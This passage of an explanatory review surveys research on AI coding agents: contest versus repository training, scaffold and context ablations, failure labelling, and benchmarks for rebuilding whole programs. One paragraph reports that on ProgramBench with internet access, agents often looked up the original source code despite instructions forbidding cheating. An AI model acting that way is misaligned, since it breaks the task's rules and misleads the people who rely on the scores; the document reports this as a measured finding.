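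Ficek and colleagues also isolated the effect of imitation by starting reinforcement learning from the untrained model and from versions already trained on the worked solutions. After 30 steps, the untrained model had gone from 21.7% to 24.9% of the available IOI points, while the version trained most on the solutions reached 48.7%. In that time, reinforcement learning could not replace what the model had learned by imitation. But imitation needs a teacher that can already solve the problems. Ficek and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they offer no evidence on how it acquired that skill.

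For IOI 2026, they used Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on solutions from GLM-5.2, another strong model, and added no reinforcement learning of their own because it would have cost too much at that size. They ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public, with the same time limits and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants and no internet access. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, above the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27.

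The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking, and the system used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors at once. It also had additions to the ordinary version of GenCorrect, including 1,000 candidate programs per problem in the last round. Ficek and colleagues later repeated the contest five times with the ordinary version, which scored 521.72 on average. Its lowest score, 495.0, was just below the best human's. The win was therefore not just luck, though another run might have lost narrowly.

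A model can win gold without specialising this narrowly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained across several domains scored 439.28 points on the IOI 2025 problems, one point above the gold threshold.

Ficek and colleagues tested their models on the IOI, the ICPC and LiveCodeBench Pro, but reported no results on repository work. They warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming. NVIDIA plans to release the version of Nemotron-3-Ultra that it used at IOI 2026. Anyone could then compare that model with its starting model on SWE-bench Verified, using the same scaffold, to see how a large amount of contest training affects repository work.

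### Scores on both tests after every stage

Wang and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, did measure both skills. They trained three models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, in a fixed sequence of stages, and tested them on LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified after each one. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, on a mixture that included both contest solutions and repository repairs. Five stages of reinforcement learning followed:

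- In the first, a separate model scored the answers for how well they matched human preferences.
- The second rewarded the models for following exact instructions.
- The third used mathematics problems.
- The fourth used 9,800 contest problems, with a reward only for programs that passed every test.
- The last used repository repairs. Like SWE-RL, it compared the patch with the human fix and did not run any tests.

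Each cell in the table gives the LiveCodeBench score first and the SWE-bench Verified score second, in per cent. The "unified" model can also answer without long reasoning.

| After this stage | 8B, reasoning only | 8B, unified | 14B, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.7 / 30.2 | 56.7 / 26.1 | 63.1 / 34.5 |
| Human preferences | 67.3 / 33.3 | 67.2 / 28.2 | 72.3 / 38.8 |
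| Exact instructions | 65.9 / 32.4 | 66.7 / 28.3 | 72.7 / 38.4 |
| Mathematics | 68.1 / 32.5 | 67.4 / 30.6 | 72.4 / 39.7 |
| Contest problems | 71.0 / 33.3 | 71.5 / 31.6 | 74.8 / 39.6 |
| Repository repairs | 71.4 / 38.5 | 71.1 / 37.2 | 74.6 / 43.1 |

Contest training raised the LiveCodeBench scores by 2.4 to 4.1 points. The same training changed the SWE-bench Verified scores by +0.8, +1.0 and −0.1 points. Wang and colleagues averaged each of these scores over four runs of the 500 tasks. At these resolve rates, variation between runs alone could give each average a standard error of as much as one point, so the training may have had no effect on repository work.

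Training on repository work also did little to help or harm contest performance. The last stage raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 3.5 to 5.6 points but changed LiveCodeBench scores by less than half a point in either direction.

Training on human preferences improved both contest and repository scores, although Wang and colleagues had removed the mathematics and contest problems from that stage. It added 9 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench and 2 to 4 on SWE-bench Verified. Across the three models, it accounts for about a third of the total rise on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning, compared with half for repository practice and 6% for contest practice. Wang and colleagues think the models became less wordy and repeated themselves less, which matters because an answer that reaches the length limit before it contains any code scores zero on either kind of task.

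In Epoch AI's "deep" world, training on contests should have raised repository scores as well as contest scores. These results look more like the "contingent" world, in which each skill needs its own training and only general habits, such as keeping an answer short, carry over.

These figures compare scores before and after each stage, and every stage builds on the last, so the table cannot show whether contest training prepared the models to learn more from the repository stage. To test that, Wang and colleagues would have had to train the models on repository repairs directly after mathematics, without the contest stage, and compare the final scores. The contest stage was also small, with 9,800 problems for models that had already trained on over a million contest solutions. The first of those solutions may have helped repository work more than the contest stage did.

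The scaffold that Wang and colleagues used probably made it easier for contest training to improve repository work. It was a simplified version of Agentless, in which the model first names the files likely to need changes and then writes the patch. Writing a patch from supplied files is closer to solving a contest problem than an agent's work is. If contest training barely helps there, it seems unlikely to help more with 150 steps of searching, editing and testing, although larger models might behave differently.

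Wang and colleagues also used the same scaffold to test a routine contest technique on repositories. They generated many patches for each issue, discarded those that broke existing tests, ran the rest against tests that the model had written to reproduce the bug, and chose among the remaining patches by vote. The 14B model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 43.1% to 53.8%. This 10.7-point gain was about three times the gain from the repository stage. Part of the contest systems' lead therefore comes from a technique that also works on repositories, provided the project has tests to filter patches with.

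Practice at long tasks may carry over to repository work better than practice at contests. Mehta and colleagues report that their group had earlier trained a model on office work that involved many tools and steps but no software engineering, and its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. That 5.8-point gain is larger than the 4.7 points Kimi K2.7 Code gained there from coding tasks, but the office-work model started much lower and had more room to improve. This was another before-and-after comparison by the company that made the tasks. It suggests that an agent can learn skills useful for repository work, such as keeping track of requirements over a long job, without writing any code. A contest problem that fits in a single reply gives little practice at that.

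## Experiments that change the tools, the context or the instructions

Researchers can keep a model fixed and change one part of a repository task: the agent's tools, the code it is given at the start, or the task description. If the change greatly raises the resolve rate, that part was probably limiting the model's performance.

### Tools and scaffolds

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. With an ordinary Linux command line and one worked demonstration, the model resolved 11.0% of the tasks. With tools designed for language models, it resolved 18.0%. These tools display 100 lines of a file at a time, summarise search results and replace a block of lines with a single command. They also reject any edit that would introduce a syntax error. Yang and colleagues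 then changed one feature at a time:

| Change to the SWE-agent tools | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| 30 lines of a file at a time | 14.3% |
| Whole file at once | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept in the context | 15.0% |

A difference of three points is only nine tasks, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The edit command made the largest difference. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use clumsy text-substitution commands, and it could not immediately see the result. Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search commands, because the model stepped through every match until it ran short of money or context.

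Editing mistakes also tended to lead to more mistakes. Attempted edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. Part of this drop is a selection effect, since difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, went the other way and took most decisions away from the model. Their pipeline always follows the same steps:

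1. Show the model the names of all the files and ask which ones probably need changes. Combine its answers with the results of a text-similarity search.
2. Show it outlines of the top three files, and ask for the relevant functions and then the exact places to edit.
3. Generate 40 patches.
4. Generate 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug, and keep the most common one that does so. Discard patches that break existing features or fail the new test, then submit the most frequent of the rest.

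With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue, while SWE-agent resolved 18.3% at $2.53. The gap may be due to the number of attempts rather than Agentless's fixed order of steps, because Agentless chose among 40 patches and SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run. To help choose a patch, the model wrote tests that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed when the human fix was applied.

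Some writers credit most of the later progress to better scaffolds. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) argues that systems without an agent loop levelled off near 20% on SWE-bench Verified while agents reached 78.4%. But the agents also used successively newer models. Agentless, which has no agent loop, had reached about 50% on Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, separated the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. They collected 9,374 runs on the Verified leaderboard from 19 agents, which combined eight scaffolds with 14 models. Almost every agent had attempted all 500 tasks. SWE-agent resolved 15.1% of tasks with Claude 3 Opus and 66.6% with Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the scaffold shifted the resolve rate by 19.4 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 for Claude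 Opus 4.5.

The decline looks smoother in those three numbers than it is. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent and OpenHands differ by 3.8 points, but a third scaffold, from EPAM, resolved 76.8%, which widens the range to 10.2 points. The Opus 4.5 comparison also uses a different pair of scaffolds. In addition, some Verified tasks are nearly impossible because they are faulty, so two agents that both score near 79% may be close partly because there is little left to gain.

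Mehtiyev and Assunção also measured how often two agents agree, meaning that both resolve a task or both fail to. Pairs agreed on 71% of tasks when both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on 93% when both used Opus 4.5. Pairs that shared the SWE-agent scaffold but used different models agreed on 47% to 85%. Much of this difference follows from the resolve rates alone, since an agent that resolves 15.1% of tasks and one that resolves 66.6% can agree on at most 48.5%. Among the OpenHands agents, pairs with different models agreed on up to 88% of tasks, as high as any pair that shared Claude Sonnet 4.

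Other comparisons fit the view that stronger models depend less on their scaffold, with exceptions. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with both SWE-agent and Claude Code on 2,000 tasks of eight types. Switching scaffolds changed the average score of the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4, by 1.1 points and that of the weakest, DeepSeek-V3, by 6.7. But the score of the small Qwen3-Coder-30B changed by only 0.9 points. In the Center for AI Safety's comparison on SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold mattered much more for GPT-5 than for GPT-5.4. A poor match between model and scaffold can still lower scores a lot. In *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored three to five times higher on C++ tasks with SWE-agent than with a scaffold called Aider.

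### Long runs and failure

Yang and colleagues observed that agents "succeed quickly and fail slowly". Successful runs had a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. This pattern is consistent with the theory that errors add up, but it would appear even if the extra steps did no harm, because harder tasks take more steps and agents fail on them more often.

Suppose an agent always takes 20 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, and that it solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its successful runs average 30 steps and its failed runs 55, even though successes and failures are the same length among tasks of the same difficulty.

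Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore made the comparison in two ways. First, they compared each agent's successful runs with its failed ones across all tasks. For all 19 agents, the failed runs were longer, by 14% to 112%. Then, for each task, they compared the agents that solved it with those that did not. They could do this for 416 tasks, since all the agents solved 29 of the others and none solved the remaining 55. On the same task, successful agents took an average of 44.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

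Comparing different agents' runs on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty but introduces differences between agents. Stronger models may read and test more, so the reversal does not prove that making a particular agent work longer would help. Showing that would require many runs of the same agent on the same task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task.

Agents' resolve rates were more closely related to how they used their steps than to how many they took. Agents that made their first edit later tended to have higher resolve rates (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of the run on testing (0.50). But an agent running ByteDance's Doubao model resolved 78.5% of the tasks with almost no testing. Each agent followed much the same routine for small and large fixes. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every kind of task, while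 agents with Opus 4.5 read for about nine steps first.

### The right files

An agent has to find the faulty code before it can repair it, and the keyword search in the original SWE-bench experiments often missed the relevant files. In 2024, 69.7% of Agentless's patches edited the right files. *FastCode* (2026) reports a search method that, with Gemini 3 Flash, ranked a correct file first for 86.1% of SWE-bench Lite issues. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B reached 75.6%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of model mattered less here than it does for whole repairs. *SHERLOC* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 100 issues, removing the tool for viewing files did the most harm to an agent's ability to locate the faulty code.

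To measure how much the search costs, researchers can tell the system where the human fix was. *Beyond Localization* (2026) did this on SWE-bench Lite with three repair systems and left the rest of each system unchanged:

| System | Own search | Correct locations supplied | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 84 of 300 | 121 of 300 | 17% |
| KGCompass | 88 of 300 | 129 of 300 | 19% |
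| ExpeRepair | 98 of 300 | 117 of 300 | 9% |

The extra information helped all three, but each still resolved fewer than half of the tasks. Some issues that a system had solved with its own search went unsolved when it was given the correct locations. This may be because searching also finds useful code outside the lines that need to change, but results can also vary by chance between runs of the same system.

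Such experiments also have to control for the format of the edits, because a formatting error would otherwise look like a failure to understand the code. In early trials for *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), seven of nine patches that a model wrote in the standard format for code changes could not be applied to the files. In the final experiment, the model quotes the text to be replaced, and an ordinary program builds the patch.

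Agents can also find the right file and still change the wrong thing. Of the 55 tasks that no agent solved in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, twelve need at most ten changed lines in a single file. The best agents found that file in all twelve tasks and edited it in ten. One of the twelve concerns Matplotlib, a Python charting library that doubles a figure's resolution setting on high-resolution screens and keeps the original value separately. When a user saved a figure to reload later, the saved copy contained the doubled value, so each cycle of saving and loading doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The human fix takes three lines and saves the original value instead. The best agent identified the doubling but tried to prevent it on screen, and edited four other files.

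Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to this sort of misjudgement about which part of a program should change. Faulty tests may explain some of the failures. The twelve tasks had an average of 2.4 hidden tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with 1.2 for equally small tasks that every agent solved. More tests can mean a harder task, but they also make it more likely that at least one test checks for something not mentioned in the issue.

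### Changes across several files

Deng and colleagues found that models' success rates on SWE-bench Pro fell sharply as the human fix changed more files. When the fix changed more than ten files, weaker open models solved almost none of the tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved over 10%. There were just 20 to 30 such tasks, so 10% is only two or three tasks.

This kind of fall is consistent with each file adding another chance of error, but GPT-5's results don't fit the simplest version of that idea. If the chance of error were the same and independent for each file, a 10% success rate on ten-file tasks would imply 79% reliability per file, and about 40% of four-file tasks would succeed. GPT-5 resolved only 25.9% of the whole set, where the average fix changes about four files. Either its result on the largest tasks was lucky, or many of its failures had causes unrelated to the number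 of files.

Nobody varied the number of files while keeping the task the same, so other differences between small and large changes may also contribute. OmniCode has the same problem because the programming language changes along with the complexity of the fix. Its complexity measure adds the number of files, the number of separate edits and a tenth of the number of changed lines. The average is 7.1 for Python tasks, 19.2 for Java and 47.6 for C++, while the best bug-fixing scores fall from 68.9% to 31.2% and 19.6%.

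### Fuller instructions

In a separate experiment on SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues kept the tasks the same but removed the written requirements and any names of functions and classes from the instructions, leaving only the description of the problem.

| Model | Full instructions | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

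About two thirds of the successes disappeared. This effect is much larger than that of supplying the correct locations on SWE-bench Lite, although the models and tasks differ.

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions and may reject correct ones. At the extreme, if GPT-5's work was just as good without the additions, the tests would have rejected about 68% of its correct changes.

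One of the tasks shows why both explanations are plausible. Open Library, which aims to have a web page for every book, wanted to use Google Books when its usual sources had no information about a title. The full instructions give the new function's exact name, `stage_from_google_books`. Nobody could reliably guess that name, and a reviewer would probably accept a different one, but a test that calls the function by name would then fail. The instructions also require the program to add new identifiers to a record's list of sources without overwriting the old ones. A maintainer might take that for granted, and a program that overwrote them would lose data. The experiment removed both kinds of information at once, so it can't show how much of the drop reflects arbitrary names and how much reflects real gaps in the models' knowledge of the project.

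Most of GPT-5's failures occurred even when it had full instructions. Essential information is missing less often from older bug-fixing tasks. Xia and colleagues judged that 10.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite lacked critical information and 4.3% contained the exact fix.

Extra guidance can also come as feedback on a first attempt. In OmniCode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 68.9% of Python bugs from the issue alone and 67.9% when it also received a failed patch and a review of the patch's faults. For Java, the best score rose from 31.2% to 44.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash could see the correct fix when it wrote the reviews, so they were better informed than a typical review. But starting from a wrong patch may have misled the agents.

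### Labels for failed runs

Several groups have used language models to sort failed runs by cause. Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label 600 failed runs from each of three models, including itself. Misread requirements accounted for 30% to 34% of the failures, incomplete or harmful fixes for 29% to 42%, and gaps in technical knowledge for only 5% to 8%. The "misread requirements" category includes editing the wrong files and missing the root cause, so it does not mean that the instructions were unclear.

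Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 choose one cause for each failed run after reading its last 20 turns. Two models appear in both studies, with SWE-agent as the scaffold each time:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Too much text for the context 32%; stuck in a loop 19%; wrong solution 11% | Incomplete or harmful fix 32.7%; too little testing 20.8%; knowledge gap 4.7% |
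| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Misuse of tools 39%; syntax error 30%; wrong solution 19%; stuck in a loop 1% | Misread requirements 34%; stuck in a loop 8.3% |

The two sets of labels differ considerably for the same models. Some of the difference comes from the tasks and the limits on each run, and some from the available categories. A judge that sees only the last 20 turns may also record the final symptom, such as a loop, and miss a much earlier mistake.

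GPT-5's results on SWE-bench Pro show how much the choice of failure categories matters. It submitted no patch in 73% of its failed runs, and the judge classified nearly all of these as tool misuse. But the results table has only three categories for runs without a patch, and none is for running out of turns or money. With the leaderboard's looser limits, GPT-5 solved about 116 more tasks, so many of the tasks it failed this way were probably within its ability.

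Both groups justify their method by citing the 87% agreement that Yang and colleagues reported between a model's labels and people's labels. That figure came from GPT-4o sorting GPT-4 Turbo's failures into nine other categories, so it is weak evidence for new judges, categories and agents. Even with 87% agreement, about 78 of every 600 labels would be wrong, which is more than the 28 failures labelled "knowledge gap" for Claude Sonnet 4. Xu and colleagues leave human checks of their judge to future work. The counts from SWE-bench Pro also contain an error, because they include 789 labelled failures for GPT-4o on a set of 731 tasks.

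In SWE-bench Pro, the judge chose "incorrect file" for only 2% of GPT-5's failures and 4% of Opus 4.1's, so on this point the labels are consistent with the experiments.

### Which explanations gain support

These experiments support the theory of missing context most, but only in a narrower form. Most failures remain even when a system is given the location to edit, so finding the right file is not the main obstacle. Information about the project's requirements matters much more on SWE-bench Pro, but that result supports the theory of faulty scoring just as well. An experiment that supplied only the function names, and then only the expected behaviour, could distinguish between the two theories.

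The evidence that accumulated errors cause failures is mixed. Failed edits made further failures more likely for GPT-4 Turbo, and success rates fall as changes involve more files. But the best evidence that long runs cause failure mostly disappears when agents are compared on the same task.

These studies do not directly test the supply-of-practice theory, but the shrinking effect of scaffolds fits it, because a model that has practised with common tools would need special ones less. The experiments neither confirm nor refute the idea that people misjudge which work is hard.

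Many of these results come from models that newer ones have since outperformed. The effects of individual tools come from tests with GPT-4 Turbo, and Agentless's lead over SWE-agent comes from tests with GPT-4o. The experiment on instructions and both sets of failure labels used models from 2025 or earlier, and the SWE-bench Pro runs also had tight limits on turns and cost. By October 2026, the top score on that benchmark's own leaderboard was more than twice GPT-5's 25.9%. Stronger models may infer more of the unstated behaviour, but they cannot guess an arbitrary function name. The comparison of scaffolds is more recent, though its newest model is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

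## Building whole programs from an exact specification

An agent may fail a repository task because the work is long or because the goal is vague, and the experiments with fuller instructions could not fully separate these causes. Another way to separate them is to ask the agent for a whole program whose correct behaviour is already defined by an existing program or a published standard, as three benchmarks from 2026 do. The work is much longer than a bug fix, but a computer can check the result almost as a contest judge would.

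### Rebuilding a program without its source code

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, requires an agent to rebuild a command-line program. The 25 targets include file utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and compression. The agent can run the original program on any input but cannot read its code. It also gets the documentation, a set of test cases, and a tool that scores its work on those cases at any time. It has no internet access and cannot download libraries.

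Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new program must print exactly what the original prints. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, so a program that only stores the known answers will fail. The original is unavailable during scoring, so the agent's program cannot pass by calling it. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

The benchmark's best-known result is a rebuild of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees in biology. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the benchmark counts them as failures because they failed one test for a rarely used command.

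Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. The models had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, but also had trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

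Reports differ on whether any model has rebuilt a very large program. The Decoder says that no model solved any of the "large" tasks, while Clark quotes the benchmark's developers as saying Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both could be right if "successfully" allows for a missed test or two, as it does with gotree. Line counts are also a poor guide to the work involved. The target qsv_select comes from a codebase of 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders columns, which is unlikely to require all that code.

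*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar challenge with 200 programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent again gets the usage documentation and the original program, which it can run but not read. It may write in any programming language and has no internet access. Unlike in MirrorCode, it never sees a test.

Another agent, which could read the original source code, wrote the tests and kept adding more to try to run every line. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code. If effort rises in proportion to size, Epoch AI's estimate for gotree implies roughly one to nine weeks of human work for a program of that length.

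Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested nine models, and none fully rebuilt any of the programs. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

### Building from published standards

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent written standards instead of a program to imitate. Its 22 projects include readers for common file formats, the front ends of programming languages and a solver for logic problems. Each comes with a task statement, the relevant standards, a fixed list of functions to implement and 10% of the tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a solution needs 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core code and would take an experienced developer weeks or months.

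The agent writes in MoonBit, a new programming language with little public code. It can submit its work repeatedly, and after each submission it learns whether the hidden tests passed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 projects, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 17, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 10. All four solved the six easy projects. The two OpenAI models' success rates fell sharply only on the eight hard projects, which suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex solved about five of those. Zhang and colleagues published the benchmark through the MoonBit project's GitHub account, so they have some incentive to show that agents can use the language.

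| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench | SWE-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines correct behaviour | Original program and documentation | Original program and documentation | Published standards and a fixed interface |
| Tests the agent can see | About 66% | None | 10% |
| Feedback from hidden tests | None | None | Pass or fail after each submission |
| Number of projects | 25 | 200 | 22 |
| Typical size | 16,000 lines for gotree | Median of 8,635 lines | 1,000 to 10,000 lines |
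| Estimated human effort | 2 to 17 weeks for gotree | – | Weeks to months |
| Best score with all tests passed | Opus 4.7: 56% | All nine models: 0% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 86% |

### Why the scores differ so much

Opus 4.7 attempted both MirrorCode and ProgramBench, so the difference between 56% and 0% must come from the tasks and conditions. Program size explains little of it, since no model fully rebuilt even the smallest original program in ProgramBench, which has 212 lines of code.

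Both benchmarks require every test to pass, so strict marking does not explain the difference either. It does affect how bad a failure looks. On SWE-AGI's six easy projects, Kimi K2.5 passed 92.0% of all tests but solved only two projects. If a program had an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it would pass them all less than once in 2,000 attempts. Real failures cluster, because one missing feature can break many tests, so full solutions are more common than this calculation suggests. For the same reason, Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is not the share of the program that works.

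Visible tests probably matter a lot. In MirrorCode, the agent can see from them which features count, and it can use the scoring tool to check whether something is still wrong. In ProgramBench, the agent has to decide what to try. In an audit, Yang, Lieret and colleagues found no test that used an undocumented option, so an agent could in principle discover everything it needed. But a program like FFmpeg behaves differently for so many combinations of options and files that an agent can observe only a fraction of them.

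The agents also put in very different amounts of work. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per program, although the rules allowed 1,000 steps and six hours. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and 33 cents. Rebuilding gotree cost $100 to $400, and one of the largest MirrorCode runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much as Opus 4.7 on ProgramBench but reached the 95% threshold on only 1.6% of the programs.

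Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramGym*, tested whether a better workflow would help. In their workflow, one session studies the original program and writes down what it does. A second session writes the new program from those notes, without access to the original. A third compares the two programs and lists the differences for the next round. If a new version still does not compile after retries, the system returns to the last version that compiled.

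The open model Qwen3.8-27B passed an average of 34.87% of ProgramBench's tests with an ordinary scaffold and 55.71% with five rounds of this workflow. It fully rebuilt one of the 200 programs in each case. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained only 1.3 points from the workflow and fully rebuilt none. The workflow thus made up for some of the smaller model's weakness, but it did not help either model get the last few details right.

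Scores on SWE-AGI are probably high because the written standards spare the agent the work of discovering requirements and the fixed interface settles part of the design. Repeated verdicts on hidden tests also help, because an agent that has overlooked something learns that it isn't finished. Newer models don't explain the scores, since Zhang and colleagues ran their tests months before the other two benchmarks appeared. The best evidence on these conditions would come from giving one agent the same programs with and without visible tests, on the same budget.

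### Programs the models may have seen

Most of the target programs are open source, so their code is probably in the models' training data. An agent that remembers how gotree works has an easier job than an engineer who has never seen it. This is a serious objection to any claim that a task represents weeks of human work, because such estimates are for someone starting from nothing.

Epoch AI screened the MirrorCode programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. The screen may have missed some memorisation. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, point out that comparing text can miss a memorised method, because two pieces of code can do the same thing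 while looking quite different.

Changing the programming language makes it harder to copy code directly. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues required models to use a different language from the original program's, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The Opus models may have done worse because they had relied on remembered code, or because they were weaker in the new languages.

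SWE-AGI is less open to this objection because so little MoonBit code exists. A model could still remember a similar program in another language and translate it. Agents could also search the web, and models do look for the original code when they can. In a separate experiment on ProgramBench with internet access, a panel of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up source code, even though the instructions forbade cheating.

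OpenAI has since tested models on building a database engine compatible with SQLite in 20 languages, including some with little public code. IT之家's *OpenAI 增强 AI 模型攻克冷门编程语言，COBOL 迁移准确率飙至 97.9%* reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 26.8%. In COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, the scores were 72.1% and 10.9%. SQLite is so widely used that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had almost certainly seen its code too, so seeing the code cannot be enough to score well. These are OpenAI's own results, and they measure tests passed, not complete solutions.

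### A compiler and a port

Two demonstrations were larger than most benchmark tasks. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described the first in February 2026. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work in parallel on a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three families of processors.

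Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but he designed the tests and the system that coordinated the agents, and he changed both when progress stopped. At first, each agent could work on a different failing test. But building Linux was a single task, so all the agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the build failed, the bug had to be in the files left to the new compiler, and different agents could work on different bugs.

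The compiler relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end of development, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

The second demonstration is a port, a translation of a program into another language. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported moving it to Rust in 11 days, with about 50 automated workflows and one engineer supervising. Unlike the agents in MirrorCode and ProgramBench, these agents had the original source code, so the port shows more about how accurately agents can reproduce a design than about how well they can create one.

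Models do not always succeed, even when they have a working program to translate. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), where models must rewrite programs in another language, the best score at the end of October was 69.83%, at about $76 and 3 hours 20 minutes per test.

Carlini works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so both accounts come from interested parties. Neither project had a comparison group, such as a team of engineers doing the same work without agents. Companies also have little reason to report failed projects. The two cases therefore show that such work is possible with expert supervision, but not how often it succeeds or how much human labour it saves.

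### Length and exactness as causes

These results are evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly because of the number of steps. If an agent with a constant risk of error had a 50% chance of completing an 80-hour job, the low end of the estimate for gotree, it would fail only about 7% of eight-hour jobs. Yet Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one that rebuilt gotree, failed 42% of the much smaller tasks in DeepSWE.

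A weaker form of the theory still holds, in which errors add up only if the agent fails to notice them. An agent that can compare its program with the original at any time will notice many. Long work on an exact specification may therefore succeed both because the goal is clear and because checking is easy. Repository tasks usually lack both advantages, since the hidden tests cover behaviour that the agent has no sure way to check.

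Vagueness can't be the whole explanation either. For ruff, the agents had the original program, its documentation, most of the tests and a large budget, but no attempt reached 99%. On MirrorCode, all the models reliably rebuilt the small programs but none solved the largest, and success on SWE-AGI also fell as the projects became harder. ProgramBench is weaker evidence because the agent has to discover the goal, which is exact in principle. This is close to the problem of missing context in a repository.

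The evidence that performance depends on the supply of practice is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex did well in a language it can hardly have practised, so its skill carried over further than some versions of that theory suggest. But training on similar tasks also helps. Yang, Bao and colleagues built 1,648 practice environments automatically and trained Qwen3.8-27B on another model's successful attempts in them. With the ordinary scaffold, the average share of ProgramBench tests it passed rose from 34.87% to 42.84%, while the share of programs on which it passed at least 95% of tests fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. That fall is only four programs, but there is no sign here that practice taught the model to finish a program completely.

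A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most MirrorCode programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can complete them in small pieces. If so, rebuilding gotree is more like solving 40 fairly separate problems than making one long chain of decisions. The compiler is only a partial counterexample, because although its components depend heavily on one another, the agents got stuck compiling Linux until Carlini found a way to divide the work.

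## Audits of the tests and maintainers' reviews of passing code

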